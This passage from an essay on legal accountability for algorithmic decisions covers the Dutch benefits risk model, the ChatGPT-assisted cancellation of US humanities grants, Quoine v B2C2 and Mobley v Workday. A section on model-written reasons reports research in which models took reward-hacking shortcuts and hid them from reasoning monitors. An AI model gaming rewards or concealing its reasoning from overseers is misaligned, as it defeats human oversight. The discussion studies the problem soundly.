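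Amnesty International went further and said that racial profiling was central to the model's design from the start. The authority had found no evidence that the department intended to distinguish by race or ethnic origin, or could foresee that its use of nationality would do so. The odds ratios support Amnesty's account of the model's effects but give little evidence of what its designers intended.

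Besides the model, the tax office had another improper tool, a list of possible fraudsters. In October 2021 the authority found that the office had kept this unlawful list for years, and the government called the authority's report "hard but justified", according to Corder in *Dutch watchdog slams tax office fraud list as privacy breach*. The authority later fined the minister €3.7 million for the list. All of these fines moved public money from one part of the state to another.

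### Compensation in 2026

Parents can qualify for compensation because the department treated them with prejudice or because the strict repayment rule was too harsh in their case. They do not have to prove that the model selected them, or why it did. Recognised victims receive at least €30,000 and can claim more for further losses.

By early 2026 the department had almost finished its individual assessments, and most of the remaining work concerned those further losses (1848.nl, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)*, 2026). A foundation that is one of the main routes to compensation handles about 300 claims a month, but would need to handle at least 675 to meet the government's target of making everyone an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt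 opnieuw in* (2026). In October the government sent parliament a bill to clarify procedures and deadlines for municipal support for parents (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, 2026).

Generous criteria also let in parents who were not victims. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about these errors, which delayed help for real victims. The ministry will not ask for the money back.

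The courts are still extending the state's liability. In a judgment published on 25 November 2026, the district court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, in a case the children had brought. A week later, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) put parliamentary questions to the government about the judgment, in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

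### The algorithm as a measuring instrument

Letting a model choose whom to check raises the question of whether the department gave away a power that it should have exercised itself. Two American legal scholars, Coglianese and Lehr (2017), considered this kind of question before the Dutch scandal became widely known. In *Regulating by Robot*, they argued that agencies may lawfully use learned algorithms, even for decisions that officials now make.

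The main constitutional obstacle is the nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may give an agency discretion only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's choices. Coglianese and Lehr argue that an agency can let an algorithm find its own rule without breaking this chain of authority, because the algorithm cannot learn anything until people give it a mathematically precise objective. That is much more guidance than the vague phrases courts usually accept, such as an instruction to regulate "in the public interest". American courts are also suspicious when Congress hands public power to private firms, because firms may use it for their own benefit, but an algorithm has no interests of its own. In their view, it works more like a measuring instrument, such as a thermometer that an inspector uses to enforce a food-safety rule without delegating any power to it.

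In a companion essay, *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) concluded that government uses of AI "fit well within existing legal frameworks". Coglianese (2021) added in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* that responsible use of machine learning might even serve expertise and democratic accountability better than current practice.

The Dutch case supports their view on delegation. People set the objective, chose the candidate indicators and decided how many files to check. The minister accepted the authority's findings and did not argue that the model had made the choice.

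The comparison with a measuring instrument holds up less well. A thermometer measures temperature, which doesn't depend on the inspector's competence. The Dutch model measured how closely an application resembled those the department had previously judged incorrect, and some of those judgements were wrong. Its objective also classed an application as "incorrect" whether the cause was a gang's fraud or a parent's missing receipt, and under the repayment rule either could cost a family everything it had received. Coglianese and Lehr can fairly answer that people chose this objective too, and chose it badly. Their argument shows only that the use of an algorithm can be lawful.

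### Did anyone choose the pattern?

Officials chose to use nationality, and someone could have explained and defended that choice in 2013, but there is no sign that anyone decided to concentrate checks on poor single parents in cities. That pattern emerged when training combined indicators that each seemed relevant to staff.

The department could still have seen this easily by listing the highest-scoring families in any month since 2013. Van Huffelen wrote that it had evaluated the model's technical performance and financial yield, but had not thought enough about the model's purpose or its output as a whole. A first attempt at such a review came in 2018, and the department properly examined the results only at the end of 2019, just after it had stopped using the model. This was the kind of carelessness Königs describes, not the kind of responsibility gap Matthias had in mind.

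People chose nationality as an input to the model, but nobody chose to concentrate checks on poor families. This distinction made little difference to political accountability or compensation. The government had already resigned when parliament received its fullest written account of the model. The distinction may have mattered more to the regulator, which fined the minister for the use of nationality and not for the concentration of checks on poor families. But its investigation was about nationality from the beginning, so the fine does not show that the regulator would have excused the concentration of checks.

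In the United States, the distinction could decide a case. A person who challenges a government practice under the Constitution's equal protection clause generally has to prove intentional discrimination, not just unequal effects. Coglianese and Lehr saw that this would make many challenges to learned algorithms difficult. A claimant could at least challenge an explicit nationality indicator as a deliberate choice, but would have no such choice to challenge if the pattern emerged from income, family size and distance, unless officials had kept the model running because of that pattern.

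The Dutch department decided that the source of the rule mattered. For its next system, it refused to reuse the old training examples and had staff write down the warning signs themselves, such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession. The signs have no learned weights, so the system would probably fall outside the EU's definition of an AI system. In September 2021 the department decided to try it on 500 rent-benefit applications. Officers would know why the system had selected a file and would tell the applicant. They could have done much the same with the old model if the department had shown them its scorecards.

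## The cancelled US humanities grants and the use of ChatGPT

Over three days in April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants, worth over $100 million in total, for books, archives, museum exhibits and other projects. Officials had chosen many of the grants after asking ChatGPT a one-line question about each project. ChatGPT gave a written explanation with every answer, whereas the Dutch officers never learned why the risk model had picked a family.

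Grant holders and scholarly associations sued the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that had awarded the grants. They also sued the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit President Trump had set up in his executive office to cut spending. On 7 May 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled for them on three separate grounds (McMahon, 2026, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*).

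### What the staff asked

An application to the NEH normally goes through outside experts, the agency's staff and a council of 26 private citizens before the chair decides. Cancellations were rare. One official who had worked there for about two decades could remember only a couple, in cases where the recipient had broken the terms of the grant.

In January 2025 the president ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), among other things. NEH staff went through the grants awarded since January 2021, when President Biden took office, and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. They passed the list to two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who had never worked in government or judged humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grants for words he called "Detection Codes", including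 "tribal", "immigrants", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot".

Fox then used ChatGPT to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked as not applicable. He pasted in the short description of each project from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and give a factual explanation in under 120 characters. This prompt is very close to the language-model version of the benefits tool, with "DEI" in place of "suspicious". Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

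McMahon quotes dozens of the answers. The Boston Symphony Orchestra had a grant to digitise fragile tapes of its Boston Pops radio concerts from 1958 to 1979, and ChatGPT answered that preserving them "promotes diversity, equity, and inclusion by sharing valuable cultural heritage". It more or less repeated the project description for a history of how plastics companies persuaded cities to rewrite their building and waste codes, and added "#DEI". It flagged a documentary about the 1873 Colfax massacre, in which a white mob killed Black citizens of Louisiana, because the film "explores a historical event that significantly impacted Black civil rights".

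The judge suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that its users wanted grounds for cancelling grants, and had answered accordingly. Nobody tested this, and ChatGPT did answer "No" to some descriptions. The wording of the question alone may explain the "Yes" answers, because most humanities projects relate to culture, history or identity, and any that do arguably relate "at all" to DEI.

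### Who decided and who signed

Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings and sent the result to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the explanations, and he later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for the job. He still saw that some of the explanations made no sense. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project if its "DEI Rationale" showed no connection with DEI, but added that "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

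The day before, Fox had told McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh testified that no such pressure had come from the White House, and that they had said it to hurry McDonald along.

DOGE staff wrote the cancellation notices, sent them from an address outside the NEH, and typed "/s/ Michael McDonald" at the bottom. McDonald's part was to let them use his name. The notices said that the grants no longer served the agency's needs and that the NEH was redirecting its money to the president's agenda. They included none of ChatGPT's explanations. About 40 grants from the Biden years survived, many of them for archives such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

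The explanations became public only because of the lawsuit. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record. None mentioned AI. After McMahon ordered it to look again, it produced about 3,700 more, including the prompt and the answers. The plaintiffs have put much of this online. The American Council of Learned Societies' *ACLS AHA MLA lawsuit discovery materials* includes the spreadsheet of grants "to cancel" and "to keep" and a video of McDonald's testimony.

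### The three holdings

McMahon's first holding was that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants. Congress gave the power to fund humanities projects to the NEH's chair, and gave DOGE no power over them. In another case, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE was a purely advisory body that Congress had not created. McMahon held that a president could not use an executive order to give such a body the power to cancel grants. McDonald testified that he had been the "final decider", but he could not explain why particular grants had survived when similar ones had not. McMahon did not believe him, and called his signature a "fig leaf".

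The free-speech holding depended on whose speech the grants paid for. A government may promote its own message and need not pay for anyone else's. But NEH grants support private speech, since recipients keep the copyright and their publications carry a notice that the views are not the agency's. The government therefore could not take back the money out of dislike for a project's viewpoint. ChatGPT had often mislabelled the projects, but this made no difference because the officials had acted on the viewpoint they thought a project expressed. McMahon also held that the officials had punished political association by cancelling grants because they dated from the Biden administration.

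The third holding was about equal protection. Intentional discrimination was much easier to prove here than it would have been with the Dutch risk model, because American courts apply "strict scrutiny" whenever a government explicitly classifies by race, whatever the officials' motives. The government must then show a compelling public interest and a measure narrowly tailored to it. The judge found explicit classifications in Fox's search terms and in hundreds of ChatGPT's explanations. For example, ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but "No" for a reading programme for veterans and others in West Texas, because it "focuses on veterans". Fox agreed under oath that the Colfax documentary was DEI, explaining that "It's focused on a singular race."

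The written explanations helped the plaintiffs in a way that a numerical risk score would not have, because the officials' own spreadsheets repeatedly listed a project's connection with Black, Jewish or female subjects as the reason for flagging it. The search terms and Fox's testimony might have been enough without the explanations, but few officials are likely to be as frank as Fox.

### The claim the court did not reach

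The Authors Guild and several individual grant holders had also claimed that the cancellations were "arbitrary and capricious". Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, an agency must examine the relevant information and satisfactorily explain its actions. An agency that changes course must also consider people who relied on its earlier position. In their amended complaint, *Am Council of Learned Socs. v. McDonald* (American Council of Learned Societies, 2026), the scholarly associations said that the government had ignored the interests of thousands of such people. Some recipients had taken unpaid or teaching-free years because their grants required it.

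McMahon did not decide this claim, which would have tested whether a 120-character answer from ChatGPT was an adequate reason for cancelling a grant. Two emergency Supreme Court orders in 2025 had made it doubtful that her court could hear such claims about cancelled grants, and the plaintiffs had already won everything the claim could have given them. The judgment is therefore not a ruling on the quality of AI-written reasons, although she clearly had a low opinion of these.

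The government must withdraw the notices and tell every recipient about the ruling, and it may not cancel the same grants again on the same grounds. McMahon awarded no damages and did not order immediate payment of the grants, because a claim for money under a federal contract belongs in a different court. The plaintiffs had sued Fox and Cavanaugh only in their official capacities, so neither owes anything personally.

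According to the American Council of Learned Societies, the government appealed on 6 July 2026 and must comply with the ruling in the meantime. The associations filed their own appeal in August 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. It concerns the closure of NEH offices and programmes, which McMahon had held the associations could not challenge. The Council gave 29 May 2026 as the date for oral argument.

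### A "chosen instrument"

The government argued that if anyone had classified the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. This reminded McMahon of a character played by the comedian Flip Wilson, who excused her behaviour by saying "The devil made me do it". She held that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument" and that there was no distinction between the two.

McMahon's reasons were all about what people had done. DOGE staff selected the tool, wrote the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. The government could not name any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. The government also could not treat the output as the act of an "independent, intervening actor". A developer might make a similar argument in a negligence case about an unpredicted output. McMahon compared the government with lawyers who file briefs citing cases that an AI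 invented. Judges punish those lawyers, and most of the lawyers accept the punishment.

The NEH case allows a direct comparison between sources of a decision rule, because the same two officials used several of them on the same grants. Fox's search terms and the decision to target grants from the Biden years were hand-written rules, while ChatGPT provided model-generated reasoning. Officials marked 1,057 of the cancelled grants as DEI and cancelled hundreds of others without that label. The judge held the government responsible for all of them on the same terms, even though nobody at DOGE could have predicted that ChatGPT would flag the Boston Pops. Matthias would presumably say that nobody could fairly take responsibility for such an output, but Fox could have noticed it by reading the spreadsheet.

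A harder case would be one where an agency defined its terms, tested the model and checked each answer, but still adopted a discriminatory one. Under McMahon's reasoning, the answer would be the agency's own because the agency had adopted it. It is less clear whether this would also be intentional discrimination, because her finding relied on the fact that officials had searched for protected groups by name and endorsed the results.

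The plaintiffs did not sue OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, and McMahon did not treat the company as accountable for anything. OpenAI's training had largely determined what ChatGPT counted as DEI, because Fox had not defined the term. But the constitutional rights in this case bind the government, not private companies, so the plaintiffs had no obvious claim against OpenAI. We can therefore infer little from its absence about what a developer might owe under other kinds of law.

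### Delegation to people and to machines

McMahon ruled only on the complaint that people without legal authority decided to cancel the grants. That is easy to confuse with another complaint about delegation, that a machine made the decision.

Under a general legal principle, often cited as *delegatus non potest delegare*, someone to whom a legislature has given a power may not pass it on without permission. The NEH's statute gives permission in one narrow case. The chair normally has to wait for the council's recommendation before deciding on an application, but the council can let the chair decide alone on requests for $30,000 or less. The council must review those decisions afterwards, and the total committed this way may not exceed a tenth of the year's funds.

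Courts more readily allow delegation within a department. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the English Court of Appeal accepted that civil servants may use a minister's powers in the minister's name, because no minister could do all the work personally and the minister still answers to parliament. American law treats subordinates similarly but is stricter about outsiders. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court held that an agency may not delegate its decisions to an outside body unless Congress has clearly allowed it.

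McMahon did not need this distinction, since on her account McDonald had not delegated anything and DOGE had taken the decision from him. ChatGPT was irrelevant to that holding, because Fox and Cavanaugh would have had no authority to cancel a grant even if they had read every application and written a careful page about each.

If McDonald had instead put the question to ChatGPT himself and cancelled whatever it flagged, he would have been the right official to do so, although McMahon doubted that anyone could cancel grants wholesale on such grounds. A court would then have had to decide whether he had used ChatGPT as a tool or delegated his decision to it. Coglianese and Lehr would probably say he had used a tool, since they compare an algorithm to a measuring instrument. They use that comparison to show that an agency may lawfully rely on a machine, whereas McMahon used the similar phrase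 "chosen instrument" to stop an agency from blaming one.

If a machine is only an instrument, it cannot hold delegated power, so to accuse an official of "delegation to a machine" is to accuse him of not deciding. American courts can already deal with that accusation, because the Supreme Court said in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) that "the one who decides must hear", although assistants may sift the evidence first. An official would probably pass this test if he read a summary from ChatGPT, looked at the application and made up his own mind, but probably not if he copied out a column of answers.

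### Can a model write the reasons?

An agency with a duty to give reasons could easily have a language model write them. The text would usually be clear, and probably better than the notices DOGE sent. But American courts also require the reasons to be genuine. McMahon cited *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed officials had contrived it. If an official simply adopts a model's "Yes", the model's explanation is genuine only if it describes what led to the "Yes".

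The format of Fox's prompt made that unlikely. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on those before it. Fox required the "Yes" or "No" first, so the explanation could not have influenced the verdict unless ChatGPT had already worked through the question in hidden text.

Asking a model for its reasoning first helps less than one might expect. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models began to choose A even when it was wrong, wrote plausible reasoning for it, and almost never mentioned the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested models trained to reason at length before answering, adding hints to the questions. When a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's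 Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent.

Those models are now old, but newer ones can have the same problem. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, which are ways to score well on a task without doing it as intended. By accident, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The model had partly learned to leave them out of its reasoning. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write there. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes work at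 OpenAI that penalised a model's reasoning on purpose, and that model also kept cheating while hiding its intent.

An agency could make the same mistake in responding to McMahon's criticism that DOGE did nothing to stop ChatGPT from discriminating by race. The easiest response would be to tell the model never to give race as a reason. Its explanations would then probably stop mentioning race, but the selection might not change at all, and the next plaintiffs would have lost their best evidence. Neither result proves that this would happen, because an instruction in a prompt is not the same as a penalty in training. But both show that when a model stops giving a reason, this is poor evidence that it has stopped acting on it.

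A better check is to change the input and see whether the answer changes. An agency could replace "Chinese American veterans" with "veterans" in a project description, change nothing else, and ask again a hundred times. If "Yes" regularly became "No", the agency would know that ethnicity had made the difference, regardless of the explanations ChatGPT gave.

An obvious reply is that human officials rationalise too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when asked directly. This is uncomfortably close to what the models that chose option A did. Courts don't normally investigate an official's actual reasoning either. They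 ask whether the stated reasons are lawful and adequate, and look behind them mainly when there are strong signs of bad faith.

This reply works against anyone who rejects a model's explanation merely because it may not describe how the model reached its answer, since many human decisions would fail the same test. But an official who gives a reason can be made to defend it under oath, where it can be checked against emails from the time, and may lose a job or a reputation over it. McDonald's claim to have been the final decider did not hold up under that scrutiny. ChatGPT can be questioned far more often than any witness, but it has nothing to lose, and its answers would be new text, possibly from a different model by then.

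A model's draft can therefore probably satisfy a duty to give reasons if an official has checked it against the file and is prepared to defend it. Fox had not checked anything against the applications, but he defended the explanation for the Colfax film when the plaintiffs' lawyers asked him about it. He thereby adopted an unlawful reason as his own, and how ChatGPT had produced it hardly mattered.

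## Two judgments on software that decides, Quoine v B2C2 and Mobley v. Workday

McMahon had little need to ask how ChatGPT worked, because officials had adopted its answers as their own. Judges in two commercial disputes paid more attention to how the software reached its output. In Quoine v B2C2, a Singapore court had to decide what a trading firm knew when its program made a deal overnight. In Mobley v. Workday, a California court had to decide whether a company that sells hiring software could be liable to the people its customers reject.

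### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. It was also the exchange's main market-maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other users could always trade. One of its programs fetched prices from other exchanges and placed these orders. B2C2, an English firm, traded on the exchange with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone.

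The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) describes how Boonen's program set its prices. It calculated them from the 20 best orders on the exchange. The calculations could not start from an empty list, so Boonen added a fallback, which he called a "deep price". If there were too few orders to work from, the program would offer to sell the cryptocurrency ether for 10 bitcoin each, when the market rate was about 0.04. Boonen had first chosen a much higher number, then 50, then 10. He wanted the deep price to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if a trade happened in very unusual conditions.

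Those conditions arose in April 2017.

1. On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords, but its staff forgot to update the program that fetched outside prices. The program stopped placing orders for ether, and the alert that should have warned them was switched off.
2. Over the next six days, other traders used up most of the remaining orders.
3. On 19 April the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.
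4. B2C2's program had too few orders to work from, so it used the fallback. Its offers at about 10 bitcoin became the cheapest on the exchange, and Quoine's software accepted them.

B2C2 sold about 309 ether in 13 trades for 3,092 bitcoin, though the ether was worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate. One of the two customers, Pulsar, owned only about 13.5 bitcoin. Early the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine reversed the trades that day, although completed orders were irreversible under its own terms, and B2C2 sued.

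### The programmer's state of mind

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. A contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party knew it. Singapore courts can also set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what somebody knew when the parties made the contract, and at midnight on 19 April nobody at either firm knew there was a contract.

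Quoine asked the court to imagine that the traders had met on the floor of an exchange that night and discussed the price. Four of the five judges rejected this as artificial, because the traders had chosen to deal through programs and had not bargained for a chance to review the results. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, and it could do only what its programmer had told it to do. The majority therefore examined the programmer's state of mind.

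The judges asked whether Boonen, when he set the fallback price, knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. The test did not require him to foresee the exact mistake. The judges would also have counted anything he learned later, up to the moment of the trades, so a programmer who discovers a fault and leaves the program running to profit from it cannot use his earlier ignorance as a defense.

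Boonen passed this test. The trial judge had found that Boonen thought trades at the fallback price unlikely and mainly wanted to protect B2C2 from the unexpected. He did not know about Quoine's fault, and to predict the outcome he would have had to foresee what the majority called "a perfect storm of events". The majority added that the two customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which was not really a mistake about a term of the contract. A wrong assumption of that kind does not make a contract void.

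Quoine had therefore broken its contract with B2C2 by reversing the trades. The courts still had to settle the damages. B2C2 lost a separate claim that Quoine held the bitcoin on trust for it.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, the fifth judge, agreed that the programs had worked as people had written them and that the contracts were not void. But he thought the court should use its more flexible powers to set the contracts aside. Any human trader who saw the trades would have realised that something had gone badly wrong, as Boonen did as soon as he looked. Lord Mance therefore thought the court should ask what B2C2 would have thought if it had known the circumstances as the trades happened. He saw no justice in enforcing trades when the error was that obvious, nobody else had come to rely on them, and the parties could easily reverse them.

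The majority took Boonen's email as evidence in his favour, since a man who had planned to exploit a breakdown would hardly have reacted that way. Lord Mance took it as proof that B2C2 knew it had received a windfall. Both can be right, because Boonen could have had no such plan in April and still have understood the situation the next morning. The judges disagreed about whether his earlier intentions or his later knowledge should matter.

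Lord Mance's answer seems fairer to the two customers, who would otherwise owe thousands of bitcoin because Quoine's staff forgot to update a program, but the majority's gives more certainty to everyone else who trades through software. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's program had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. B2C2 did not rely on those sales in its argument, but they show how quickly other people can become involved.

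### If nobody had set the price

The majority's reasoning covers deterministic programs. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own". The majority did not take up that possibility and said any fundamental redesign of the law on algorithmic trading might be for the legislature.

The word "deterministic" covers two properties of Boonen's program, that it was repeatable and that it was written by hand. A learned policy isn't written by hand, but it can be just as repeatable if its developer freezes it after training. A court could ask Boonen why he had picked 10 bitcoin, but nobody could explain why training had produced a particular price.

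B2C2 could instead have trained a model to maximize profit using years of market records. If those records included a few breakdowns, the model might have learned to demand absurd prices whenever orders ran out. A court could still apply much of the majority's test. It could ask whether the developers had seen such orders in trials, whether they understood that only a faulty system would accept them, and whether they had used the model anyway. The majority expressly included the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm", so a court could look beyond whoever wrote the code.

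This would make the result depend heavily on testing, and it could reward firms that don't test. A developer who had never examined the model's behaviour might honestly know nothing about these orders, while a more careful rival would have test records that could be used as evidence against it. The Singapore Court of Appeal treats wilful blindness as knowledge, which would cover a developer who deliberately avoided finding out but not one who was merely careless. A court could still decide that the careless developer ought to have known, but the other side would also have to prove unconscionable conduct. Lord Mance's approach largely avoids the problem because it depends on how the trade would have looked to a person at the time, so it works the same way for a hand-written rule, a learned policy and a language model.

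### A hundred rejections and one defendant

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. From 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and by his account all of them rejected him. He applied for one customer-service job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, for discrimination by race, age and disability.

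Workday's software runs the web pages where people apply for jobs, and optional features help recruiters sort the applications. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) lists the three features now in dispute. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with the job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants recruiters might want to reconsider. According to Workday, two companies built these features and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to use them and how to configure them.

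Suing the vendor helped Mobley because one rejection by one employer proves very little, while Workday was the common factor in all of his. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin compared his record to that of one employer rejecting more than 100 qualified applicants like him. But suing the vendor also made it harder to claim, under California law, that Workday helped employers to discriminate. Lin dismissed that claim, with permission to amend it, because Mobley had not alleged that any particular employer had discriminated.

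The federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was a legal agent to which its customers had delegated part of their hiring. She rejected his alternative argument that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not shown that it finds candidates for employers.

She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. Even if Workday knew that its tools had unequal effects, that would not show that it intended them. His disparate impact claims survived. For these, a claimant must identify a practice that causes significantly worse results for a protected group, but does not have to prove that anyone intended those results. It therefore matters much less than in *Quoine* that nobody wrote the rule. The Singapore judges had to consider what the programmer knew because the law of mistake depends on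 somebody's knowledge, whereas an applicant who claims disparate impact can rely on the results.

### The test of July 2024

Workday said it was only a software vendor. Lin answered that, on Mobley's account, Workday's software was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than "simply implementing in a rote way" the criteria that employers set. She contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort people by date of birth and removes everyone over forty. In that case, the spreadsheet's vendor is not the employer's agent, and neither is the company whose email service delivers the rejections.

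The judge in *Mobley* did not think it mattered whether a person or a program did the screening, because courts had always looked at the function an employer delegated, not how the agent carried it out. She cited *Spirt* (1982), in which a court held a benefits administrator liable because its mortality tables led to higher pension payments for men. She thought Workday's argument would have let the administrator escape liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

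At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the filter. If the employer did not know and the vendor was not liable either, it seemed to Lin that nobody would be. This gap in liability would differ from the one Matthias described, because the vendor in her example knows what it is doing and the filter was not learned by a machine.

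A judge deciding a motion to dismiss must assume that the claimant's factual allegations are true. Lin therefore held only that Workday could be liable as an agent if Mobley proves what he alleges. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate or that Workday acted as an employer's agent.

### Collective action and a missing regulator

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley's age claim go ahead as a collective action, which other people with similar claims can choose to join. The claim had to clear a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). She found that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. In July she extended the collective to features from HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired in 2024.

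The case is large, but its size is often exaggerated. Workday told the court in 2025 that its customers had received more than 1.1 billion applications between 2020 and 2024. That figure includes all applications that passed through the platform, from people of every age, not just those that its AI features scored. More than 15,000 people have joined the case so far. The preliminary ruling is also easier to obtain than a final one, because judges take "a more exacting look" at whether the claims are similar once the parties have gathered evidence (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025).

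Mobley has meanwhile lost most of the government's support. In April 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal regulator for discrimination at work, filed a brief in favour of vendor liability. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) calls the EEOC's position "novel". In January 2025, a week into the second Trump administration, the EEOC took down its 2023 guidance on AI in hiring, which had explained that the law on disparate impact covers employers' use of algorithmic tools. That April the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. Private claimants can still sue, because none of this changed the statutes, but they have probably lost the EEOC's support.

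In January 2026, Workday argued that the age discrimination statute does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. Judge Lin had relied on an earlier judgment that applicants can sue, but Workday said that judgment rested on deference to the EEOC. The Supreme Court had ended that kind of deference in *Loper Bright* (2024), when it told judges to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. Lin replied that the earlier judgment had not depended on deference. In March, Workday asked for permission to appeal immediately.

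In June she again refused to dismiss the claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). She also kept the claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. These rulings are procedural too.

### Can a vendor be an agent if nobody can inspect its rules?

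An agent normally works under the direction of a principal, the person or firm it acts for. Mobley fits this description poorly, because employers cannot see the rules inside Workday's tools, let alone direct them. Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that employers still have enough control for an agency relationship.

The argument starts from the word "agent", which the statutes do not define. In *Nationwide v. Darden* (1992), the Supreme Court held that such a term normally keeps the meaning that judges have developed for it over time. Chang takes that meaning from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of American agency law, which requires four things:

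- the principal agrees that the agent should act for it;
- the agent acts on the principal's behalf;
- the principal has a right to control the agent;
- the agent accepts, or simply does the work.

Chang thinks only control is in doubt. But under the *Restatement*, someone can be an agent even if the principal has no right to control the agent's "exercise of professional judgment", and a right of control still counts if the principal never uses it. A client may be unable to follow her lawyer's reasoning, but she can give instructions or find another lawyer. An employer can likewise end the contract with Workday, switch off a feature, change its settings, audit the results or overrule them. The employer keeps the right of control while the vendor does the screening, an arrangement Chang calls "Functional Control Inversion".

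Chang concludes that the withdrawal of the EEOC's guidance leaves the agency theory intact. That seems right, because Lin based the theory on the text of the statutes and on earlier judgments, not on the guidance.

The argument about control has a weakness, though, because it would cover almost any software. A firm that uses a spreadsheet can also cancel its subscription, change the settings and ignore the result. Chang therefore needs another test to distinguish an agent from a supplier of tools.

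That test is "decisional weight", or how far the vendor's output determines the decision in practice. A vendor that supplies a database of candidates without scoring them has only provided a tool. If its software rejects people before any human sees their applications, the vendor is an agent. If the software makes recommendations, the vendor is an agent when recruiters almost always follow them, but not when recruiters treat them as one consideration among several. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download is not the agent of an employer that runs it, because the employer has not delegated anything to the company.

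Chang also considers the objection that such liability would cripple the software industry. Staffing agencies have faced this liability for decades and survived. Vendors and their customers can also agree by contract who bears the cost, although this does not settle what either owes a rejected applicant. Colorado's legislature has addressed by statute how fault is divided between developers and deployers.

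### Workday's objections

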